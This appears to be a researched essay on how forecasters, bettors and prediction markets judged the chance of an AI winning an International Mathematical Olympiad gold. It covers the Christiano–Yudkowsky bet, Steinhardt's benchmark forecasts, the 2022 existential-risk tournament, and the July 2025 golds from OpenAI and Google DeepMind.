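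Contestants get three problems on each of two days, and the last problem each day (3 or 6) is normally the hardest. Christiano would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. His rule was to pick problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases he would pick problem 3. Combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangements, often need a new argument. A machine can solve many geometry and algebra problems by following standard procedures.

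### One bit against an eighth

Christiano scored the forecasts by the logarithmic rule, comparing how surprised each man would be by the outcome. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's forecast of "more than 16%" as exactly 16%.

| Outcome | Surprise at 8% | Surprise at 16% | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3.64 bits | 2.64 bits | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

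The possible gains are lopsided because both forecasts made a gold unlikely. Christiano would have to win nearly eight such bets to gain what Yudkowsky would gain from a single gold. But each man, judging by his own probability, could expect to gain only about 0.04 or 0.05 bits. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he believed it. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold, but without one he would have lost more than at his original figure.

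The post originally proposed that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. A reader thought these factors were far too large, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested about 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

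He also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, roughly doubling the odds of each.

### What readers objected to

Several readers doubted that a problem's difficulty for humans was a good guide to its difficulty for machines. One pointed to problem 3 of the 2005 olympiad, an inequality that a program could prove in one line with a standard technique. An AI could solve such a problem without ingenuity if it were the hardest one set, so this reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win a gold.

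Christiano conceded much of this. He put the chance of a similar inequality appearing in the hardest slot at 2% or 3% a year, or perhaps 10% over the four contests, and gave a serious effort a 50% chance of then solving it. Together, those estimates imply a 5% chance from this route alone, above his stated 4%. He left the forecast unchanged but said he might ask for a better definition if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on it.

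A former silver medallist, who had recently served on the jury of a harder contest, disagreed. In the medallist's view, existing algebraic methods could probably solve most olympiad geometry, worth up to 14 points, and an easy combinatorics problem seemed solvable by 2024. Solving one or two medium problems as well might then be enough for gold. The medallist thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 olympiad paper, with no hope of solving the combinatorics problem at number 6. In 2025, two AI systems scored exactly 35 points and failed to solve problem 6, which was also combinatorics. However, they were general language models, and the medallist had imagined a collection of dedicated solvers.

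Another objection was that Yudkowsky's figure was not unusual. One reader believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano thought the wider world was more divided and that most AI academics would agree with him, though neither he nor the reader cited a survey. He was still uneasy about the bet, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view. A third reader posted an estimate of 30%, citing only intuition.

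### The market, from 58% to yes

One of Christiano's readers opened a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on future events with play money. Its price soon stood at 58%, more than three times Yudkowsky's figure. One trader thought this was absurd and bet it down to 40%, calling the trade a steal but expecting the stake to stay locked up for years. Someone with a limited balance can earn more on questions that settle next month, so few people bother to correct the price of one that settles in three years. Because a wrong price could last for this reason, the early prices are poor evidence of what anyone believed.

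After DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score in July 2024, the market price was about 69%. Early in 2025 traders were buying at 81% to 85%, and one called the rise "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

By then some of the disagreement was about the rules. One trader argued that a new model should count if it earned a gold on the 2024 paper, provided it had never seen the problems. Another said the AI had to exist before the contest it attempted. Christiano settled this by saying he would judge "based only on the 2025 IMO". That spring a trader on Manifold declined to bet. The trader argued that solutions to olympiad problems appear online within a day, so any model released late in the year would have seen them, and the outcome would depend on whether two people thought the test had been fair. The trader wrote that nobody could be more than 80% sure of that.

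A sceptic on Manifold noted that AlphaProof, DeepMind's main system in 2024, could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with problem 6, and had taken days instead of the four and a half hours allowed per session. Manifold's price was still 82% that spring, but it had fallen to 45% shortly before the July contest. A gold therefore carried about 1.2 bits of surprise at the last price before the contest, compared with 0.3 at the spring price.

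OpenAI announced its gold on 19 July, and the market price jumped to 93%. One of Christiano's readers thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result.

### What Christiano agreed to count

Before the contest, Christiano had explained in a comment on Manifold when he would concede. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He ruled out partial credit, changes to the system after its makers had seen the problems, and making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best. The AI had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. Both companies reported complete solutions to five problems, so the ban on partial credit made no difference.

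Yudkowsky and Christiano never quite agreed on the event they were forecasting. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", tested on past olympiad problems that the AI had not seen. Christiano forecast success by an AI built before the contest itself. He said that if attempts on the 2025 paper had counted until December, he would have raised his 8% to about 10%, and Yudkowsky would have earned 0.7 bits instead of 1. He would have given a "much much higher" probability to success on any past paper at any time. These differences could have made the forecasts harder to score, but the golds came within days of the contest and satisfied both versions.

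### Did an AI solve the hardest problem?

For 2024, the answer depends on Christiano's exceptions. DeepMind's systems solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6. In a chat about the three formal proofs among users of the proof language Lean (Jiang, van Doorn and Wieser, 2024), van Doorn singled out the one for problem 6 as especially impressive. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted under his rule instead, and the systems did not solve it.

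If the rule had always chosen problem 6, only the time limit would have saved the forecast. Christiano had written the exception two and a half years earlier, for just this situation, so he can't have invented it to escape a bad result.

In 2025 the rule selected problem 6 because it was a combinatorics problem. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved it. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), problem 6 was much harder than anything an AI system had solved until then, and the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve. A later post, *Hurtling through 2026*, says that all the models with golds failed to solve problem 6.

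The event Christiano gave 4% did not happen on these two papers. He had warned in 2022 that a gold was a noisy measure for machines because it depended heavily on which problems came up, and that he was more confident in his belief about the hardest, least routine ones. He had also guessed that an AI with a gold had only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no credit against him for it. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the results of the challenge were "not super clear cut". That seems fair for Christiano's view of olympiad mathematics as a whole, but the result was clear on the gold forecast alone.

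### Five hundred dollars at even odds

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes a second bet, this one for money, against Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's research institute. The terms followed a Metaculus question without its open-source condition, and Mowshowitz agreed to decide any dispute. The test had to be the most recent olympiad, which excluded old exam papers whose solutions a model might have memorised.

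The odds were even, so if the bet reflected belief, azsantosk thought a gold more likely than not. This forecast was easier than Christiano's and Yudkowsky's because it came a year and a half later, after GPT-4's release. One commenter put the chance at 30% to 35% for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. Others called that restriction unreasonable because human contestants also practise on old papers. The July 2025 golds met the condition of the bet.

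Vassar had asked what azsantosk would conclude from losing. azsantosk replied that losing would mean search methods like AlphaGo's are much harder to apply to mathematics than to games, and that superintelligence was further away than azsantosk had thought. azsantosk believed that once machines beat humans at mathematics, humans would have no fundamental advantage left. Several commenters disagreed, and one expected machines to master contest mathematics while staying incompetent at most real-world tasks, as Go programs are.

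Christiano, who also joined that discussion, thought olympiad problems were easier than the work scientists do, but not very far from it. He wrote that a gold in 2023 would make him expect transformative AI well before 2030. In February 2022 he had said only that a gold might raise his probability for 2040 to 40%, and a reader asked whether he had changed his mind. The two statements are compatible because a gold's significance depended heavily on its date, and one in 2023 would have been much more surprising than one in 2025.

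### Why a factor of two settles so little

Christiano explained his error on Manifold before the 2025 contest. He thought his first, extreme estimates were a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked out the claim he disagreed with most. He thought that wanting to stay consistent with those estimates had then kept his final figure down. He said the larger reason was that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Little of this explanation concerns theories of AI progress. He wrote it more than three years after the 2021 comments, but they support the point about difficulty, because his estimate rose when he looked at old papers, before any AI had improved.

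Christiano had listed other reasons for caution in the original post. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, so the bet did not test whether trends continue. Few people had invested in the field, so a sudden advance there would not contradict his belief that progress is smooth where many compete. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. Christiano called the bet "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

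How the two men chose the question also matters. Yudkowsky pointed out that they settled on it only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. Nobody could settle those by 2025. The olympiad question was the only claim they considered that they could score soon, and a surprise on it would favour Yudkowsky.

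If a reader gave the two worldviews equal odds and believed that each implied exactly the probability its defender stated, the gold would raise their confidence in Yudkowsky's from 50% to 67%. With the sceptical commenter's preferred Bayes factor of 1.05, it would rise only to 51%. When the result came, one reader of the post admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

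The route to the gold also fits both accounts. Yudkowsky had imagined startling headlines one year and an olympiad gold the next, and that happened, a year later than in his example. But DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and the 2024 score is about as good an intermediate step as someone who expects progress in steps could want.

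## Two forecasting contests on machine mathematics, 2021 and 2022

Christiano and Yudkowsky each had a theory to defend. In 2021 and 2022, larger groups made forecasts about machine mathematics in two contests that paid for accuracy. These groups also underestimated progress, and they left a fuller record of their forecasts and reasoning.

### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks. For each one, forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy, and assigned probabilities to the possible scores.

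One of the four benchmarks, MATH, came from Steinhardt's own research group. Its problems come from school mathematics competitions. The solver has to produce an answer, not pick one from a list, so guessing earns almost nothing. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The group had found that larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and thought substantial progress would need new algorithms. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that draws on exams from high school to professional level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos, and the other tests whether it can classify small pictures altered to fool it.

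| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If those intervals left 5% at each end, the crowd had given scores this high less than a 5% chance. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four unrelated 90% intervals only about 5% of the time, but MATH and MMLU are related because a better language model raises both scores. The score on altered pictures was below the forecast, so the crowd did not underestimate AI on every test.

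The forecast for MATH was so far off partly because of a coincidence of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited until July, the best score would have stayed near 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little optimistic. But Minerva was still far ahead of what the forecasters expected. They had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva reached in ten months roughly the score they thought would take almost four years. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

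### Was Steinhardt surprised too?

In August 2021 Steinhardt was surprised by how high the crowd's forecasts for MATH were. He had expected the problems to stay hard for some time and wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He wrote "This still just seems wild to me" about the idea that a model might get 80% right by 2028 or so. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and said he wanted to know how they had arrived at their numbers. He was surprised again a year later, when the score had passed even their forecast.

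His remarks from 2021 don't include a probability, however, and Steinhardt himself says he had only "somewhat" registered a prediction.

He also argued in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. The evidence for this is thin. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and he remembered someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He acknowledged that no researchers had recorded forecasts he could check.

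One researcher's forecast became public in July 2025, when OpenAI announced its olympiad gold. Alexander Wei, a former doctoral student of Steinhardt's, recalled that in 2021 Steinhardt had made him forecast progress. Wei had predicted a MATH score of 30% by July 2025 and "thought everyone else was too optimistic", according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. He was recalling the forecast four years later, to show how fast the field had moved. However, hindsight bias would normally have pulled the figure he remembered towards the actual result, and it was still far from it.

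### Careless forecasters or a surprising result?

The Hypermind forecasters had little reason to work hard. The prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000 for all four years, or about $80 per person. On some questions, the site also limited how widely they could spread their probability, which would have made their intervals too narrow.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, discussed that limit in the comments on Steinhardt's post. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU score would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. The limit had mattered less on MATH, where he was 90% sure that the score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

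Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, provided a better test because low pay and a clumsy website couldn't explain their errors. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's score in 2022 was around their 75th percentile for 2026, meaning they had given only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

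One reader suggested that the forecasters could have done better by looking at several young benchmarks, which might have led them to keep a much wider range. MATH was new and researchers had tried few models on it, so its early scores were weak evidence of how hard it would turn out to be. Scores on LAMBADA, the last-word test on which GPT-3 later did well, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. The reader thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to working this out after the fact.

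### The second year and how it was retold

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, slightly below his median (41st percentile), and the MMLU result was 86.4%, above it (66th percentile). *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, should already give 74.2%.

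GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, set the MMLU record. One forecaster had known its score many months before the public did, and wrote in the comments that they had not forecast on the MMLU question for that reason.

Steinhardt concluded that experts had done better than general forecasters this time, the reverse of his impression a year earlier. He thought effort might explain the difference, because in 2022 he had been thinking of researchers' hallway remarks, whereas now he had formal predictions. He also acknowledged that experts who register a forecast may be better forecasters than those who don't. His comparison rested on only two questions, and he was one of the forecasters he was ranking.

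*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes three errors about this second year, each of which makes the surprise look larger or more general than it was. It says that forecasters "again underestimated progress" and cites the MATH result at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, but a result below his median means he expected more progress than occurred. It also says that experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters. Steinhardt guessed this about 2022, but he found the opposite in 2023. Finally, it calls the Hypermind participants "professional superforecasters", though at least one of them, Lifland, said he did not hold that title.

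### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts to discuss the questions. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, then let everyone revise their forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments.

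The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. They could score forecasts of the next few years against what happened. For distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good rationales, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

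Tournament participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among domain experts. Participants also forecast future scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of how well a model understands long passages.

In 2025 the institute assessed the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last column of this table is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

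| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were less surprised by each outcome, but they had also given each one less than a 50% chance. Their 8.6% forecast for a gold was close to Christiano's 8%.

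The superforecasters clearly thought a gold in 2025 very unlikely, but the figure of 2.3% is probably less exact than it looks. When asked what year advanced AI would arrive, participants gave a middle date and the two ends of a 90% interval. If they answered the olympiad question the same way, 2025 fell before the earliest date that most superforecasters named, and the exact probability depends on how the institute filled in the rest of the curve.

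If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who was right about that would do well on all of them. The true factor is therefore much smaller, perhaps close to the ratio for a single question.

Hadshar reports that nine AI experts forecast the arrival of advanced AI and five answered a question about artificial general intelligence, while around thirty superforecasters answered each question. If similarly few experts answered the olympiad question, one or two of them could have changed the experts' figure substantially.

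### A head start on Minerva

Some of the experts' advantage on MATH may have come from learning about Minerva sooner. Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, appeared just as the first round of forecasts was due. In that round, superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had shown poor intuition, but also that the experts might have known about Minerva in time.

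Superforecasters raised their forecasts once they had time to catch up, though they stayed below the experts. The experts' final median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. In August 2023, Steinhardt compared both groups' forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd, which gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should be exceeded only 5% of the time, so by this measure both groups were overconfident. Steinhardt's own median was almost the same as the experts', but he gave more probability to very high scores.

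So the experts' lead has at least two parts. Working in the field meant they knew of a published result earlier, but a superforecaster can remove that advantage by reading the same paper. They also expected more from later progress, and the two groups still differed on this after months of discussion.

### Why the lead on AI doesn't carry over

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The most accurate and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from chance.

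The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, which offset some of their advantage on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

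In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. The same pattern would appear if people tend to believe in the technology they work on, whether or not they can tell which technologies are about to succeed. Two fields can't establish such a tendency, and the AI and climate experts were different people, so a good forecast by the AI experts isn't evidence of the climate experts' skill. Still, a reader who learned only about the AI questions would have too high an opinion of experts as forecasters.

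Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was better than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

That is less bad for the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and a simple rule does well on those almost by design. In the summer of 2021, a forecaster who assumed no change on MATH would have predicted 6.9% for every future date. The rules would be a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to notice the rare cases of rapid change.

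The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The experts' lead on AI benchmarks therefore does not show that they were right to rate the danger from AI higher than superforecasters did.

### The reasons they gave

Hadshar collected the arguments in the teams' rationales. These concern the arrival of general or very powerful AI and its risks, not the olympiad, so they show how participants thought about AI progress but not necessarily why they forecast a gold in 2035. By the time they wrote the rationales, the teams included both superforecasters and experts, and it is seldom clear from the summaries who argued what. But several of the arguments for slow progress include claims that also apply to mathematics.

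The most common argument was that larger models would not be enough. One team wrote that "current AI research is a dead end for AGI", and another expected that at least one change of paradigm would be necessary, at a time nobody could predict. For mathematics, this was partly right. GPT-4 achieved the best MATH score of 2023 after its makers had trained it to write out its solutions step by step, and Steinhardt credited part of the gain to the larger model and part to the new method. The systems that won the olympiad golds also relied on new ways of training, but they were still language models. Forecasters who doubted that scale alone would be enough assumed that the missing methods would take a long time to find, but those methods arrived in less than three years.

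Some participants pointed out that AI was about 75 years old and that its enthusiasts had repeatedly promised too much too soon. One rationale said that "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic". Simon's chess prediction, which came true thirty years late, is the sort of case they had in mind. But bold promises by a few famous people about human-level AI are a poor guide to the errors paid forecasters make about next year's test scores. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI, described in a later Open Philanthropy study, found only inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. On mathematics, the latest evidence pointed the other way, since Minerva had just scored far above the Hypermind forecasts.

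One team thought Metaculus was underestimating how hard it would be for an AI to become general, and another cited a claim that the site was too optimistic about technology. The outcomes in mathematics don't support either criticism. Metaculus did at least as well as anyone in Steinhardt's comparison for 2023. After Minerva, Metaculus's forecast for an olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, according to a reader of Steinhardt's first post. That pointed to 2029, which was four years too late but six years closer than the superforecasters' median.

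Participants also doubted that there would be enough data. One team noted that most human behaviour isn't digitised, and that AI had succeeded only where large collections of reliable information existed. This may still be a sound reason to expect slow progress on many everyday tasks, but it was a bad one for contest mathematics, because people have published many problems with full solutions and a computer can often check a final answer. If the forecasters applied this argument to the olympiad, they were wrong to treat mathematics as a typical hard task.

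One team also expected money to limit progress. It used an earlier estimate to argue that a single training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay, if spending on the largest runs kept growing at the same rate. No run came anywhere near that cost, so the growth in spending did slow. Scores on MATH rose anyway, because researchers found ways to get more from each dollar. Other teams mentioned war, new laws or a deliberate slowdown, but none of these stopped work on mathematical AI before July 2025.

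The teams' rationales also included the opposing arguments. One noted that machine learning had recently reached milestones "faster than expected". On the MATH question, a forecaster cited Steinhardt's contest, in which everyone had "vastly underestimated progress", and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Yet by the end, superforecasters still gave the MATH score that models later reached less than half the probability that experts gave it. The debate seems to have changed few minds on the larger questions either. During the tournament, superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI converged, while experts' estimates diverged. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

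## The olympiad golds of July 2025: the last forecasts and the first reactions

In 2022 the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. By early July 2025, traders on Manifold put the odds at nearly even. Someone who had followed these forecasts had little reason to be astonished when an AI won gold that month. But hardly anyone had forecast that the winners would be general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, and some of the people who built the models had not expected it either.

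### How the olympiad awards its medals

The olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points. Graders mark the proofs and give little partial credit. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order. The organisers award medals by rank, with gold for about the top 8%, so the gold cutoff changes from year to year. Four full solutions were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five. The cutoff depends only on how the students do, so an AI can win gold without showing any new ability if the problems happen to be hard for people and easy for machines.

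### From Lean to ordinary English

The researchers who set the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019 imagined that a specialised program would win it. The program would receive each problem in the formal proof language Lean and answer in Lean, so that a computer could check every step.

DeepMind's early systems were of this kind. AlphaGeometry, which the company presented in January 2024, wrote proofs in a language made for school geometry. It could solve 54% of the olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, and its successor reached 84% a year later, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Manon Bischoff, a science writer who reported on the first version, thought a gold was still a few years away, but it took eighteen months.

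In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, together solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of the gold cutoff. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say the computation took two to three days.

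AlphaProof's best result was problem 6, which almost no student solved. Contestants had to prove that functions with a certain property also had another. A mathematician would establish general facts about such functions and build on them, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had worked through a long list of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembles AlphaProof's. AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both combinatorics, where there seemed to be no way to reach an answer by brute force.

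After this result, a forecaster only had to assume one more point and a faster computation to predict a gold. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* wrote, "It's over." According to figures in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast for the year of the first AI gold had already moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Each of these dates was too late, the last by only one year.

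Language models were improving by another route. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This training is easy to automate when the answers are numbers, because a computer can check them, but there is no such simple check for a proof in ordinary language. The models therefore became good at contests with numerical answers but remained poor at proofs.

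Reasoning models at first did poorly on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the international contest and is about as difficult. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that they averaged less than 5% of the points when experts graded their full proofs within days of the March contest. By July, several public models could solve problems 1 and 4, the easy ones. Google had announced in May that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also solve problem 2, and reported a total score of 49%.

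### Burnham's forecast before the contest

Greg Burnham, who writes about mathematics for Epoch AI, published his expectations shortly before the July contest. They are unusually useful because he gave separate probabilities for specialised systems and for language models:

- **70%** that AlphaProof would win a gold, almost always by grinding out its proofs.
- **5%** that AlphaProof would impress him with its creativity.
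- **60%** that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems and so win a bronze or silver.
- **5%** that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution to any problem.

Burnham thought that a gold for AlphaProof might mean nothing new, since it could come from a favourable set of problems. He was especially wary of geometry, which AlphaGeometry could already handle. A silver or gold for a language model would show that such models had become better at proofs. He most wanted to see a creative solution, because it would suggest that AI could go beyond its training in other fields too. He thought the contest would probably produce no such surprise.

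Burnham gave no explicit forecast for a language model solving five of the six problems, as happened, but his figures imply one. The model would have to solve at least one of the two hard problems, 3 and 6, and he put the chance of that at 5% at most. The actual result therefore carried at least 4.3 bits of surprise for him, while a gold for AlphaProof, which he thought likely, would have carried only 0.5.

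On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Burnham wrote that he was "pretty happy with how my predictions are holding up". He admitted that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon, but called the result clear progress and "not *too* surprising". In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one reader called his arguments "so prescient", while another quoted the 5% and concluded that the result was entirely unexpected.

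Burnham argued in his defence that problem 3 had been unusually easy. More than 15% of the students solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. One reader, using a chart of past difficulty ratings, estimated an 8% chance of such an easy problem in that position. If Burnham had thought a language model would solve such a problem half the time, that would account for four of the five percentage points in his forecast. So his 5% was reasonable given past contests, and part of his surprise was at how easy the problem was rather than at what the models could do.

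### What the traders were pricing

Prediction markets covered a broader question. The long-running market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts stood at 45% just before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered the 2025 contest alone. An undated copy from before the contest shows it at 44%, with 294 traders, and an earlier copy shows 65%, with 36 traders. On Kalshi, where people trade with real money, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* was priced at 30 cents on the dollar in about April.

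These prices depended partly on whether traders expected a company to enter and publish its score. Google had said very little about AlphaProof since the 2024 contest, and Burnham thought it might not appear. One forum reader recalled that a market price fell from 50% to about 26% in the week before the announcement because there was no news of anyone trying. If so, the traders wrongly took the companies' secrecy as a sign that none of them was trying. The gold carried 1.2 bits of surprise at a price of 44% and 1.9 bits at 26%.

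The markets also counted a gold from a specialised system and one from a general language model as the same event. None of these prices shows how surprising traders would have found the actual result.

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the result "was not expected" and that prediction markets had thought a gold unlikely. His description of the markets is fair for the last few days, though a little strong for a price of 44% or 45%. It would have been wrong in the spring, when Manifold's traders put the chance above 80%.

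The record from the real-money site Polymarket is more misleading. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows that 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on the site's question, and that late trades valued "No" at 99.9 cents. Under the rules, the question would resolve to yes only if the Grand Challenge or another prize, the AIMO, had a winner, so traders were betting on the prizes rather than on whether an AI would win a gold. The Grand Challenge's open-source condition ruled out both companies' unreleased models. Someone who found only this page might wrongly conclude that no AI won a gold in 2025.

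### Two scores of 35

The day before OpenAI's announcement, public models still looked far from a medal. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark, tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out, so that no model can have seen the solutions in training. It puts the best public models slightly below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points out of 42 and no other model averaged more than 7. Even to get these scores, a model wrote 32 attempts for each solution it submitted and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament.

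On 19 July Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved problems 1 to 5, for 35 points. It had no tools or internet access and worked under the contest's time limits. OpenAI hired three former olympiad medallists to grade each proof, and they agreed on every score. Two days later Google DeepMind reported that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved the same five problems for the same score. The olympiad's own coordinators graded its answers by the standards they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the olympiad, said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

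The two companies described their methods only in outline. Both models explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and general hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI's researchers stressed that they had used general techniques and done very little work specific to the contest. A third company, Harmonic, later announced that its model had solved the same five problems with formal proofs. This was much closer than the other two results to the gold Burnham had thought likely, though his forecast was about Google's systems.

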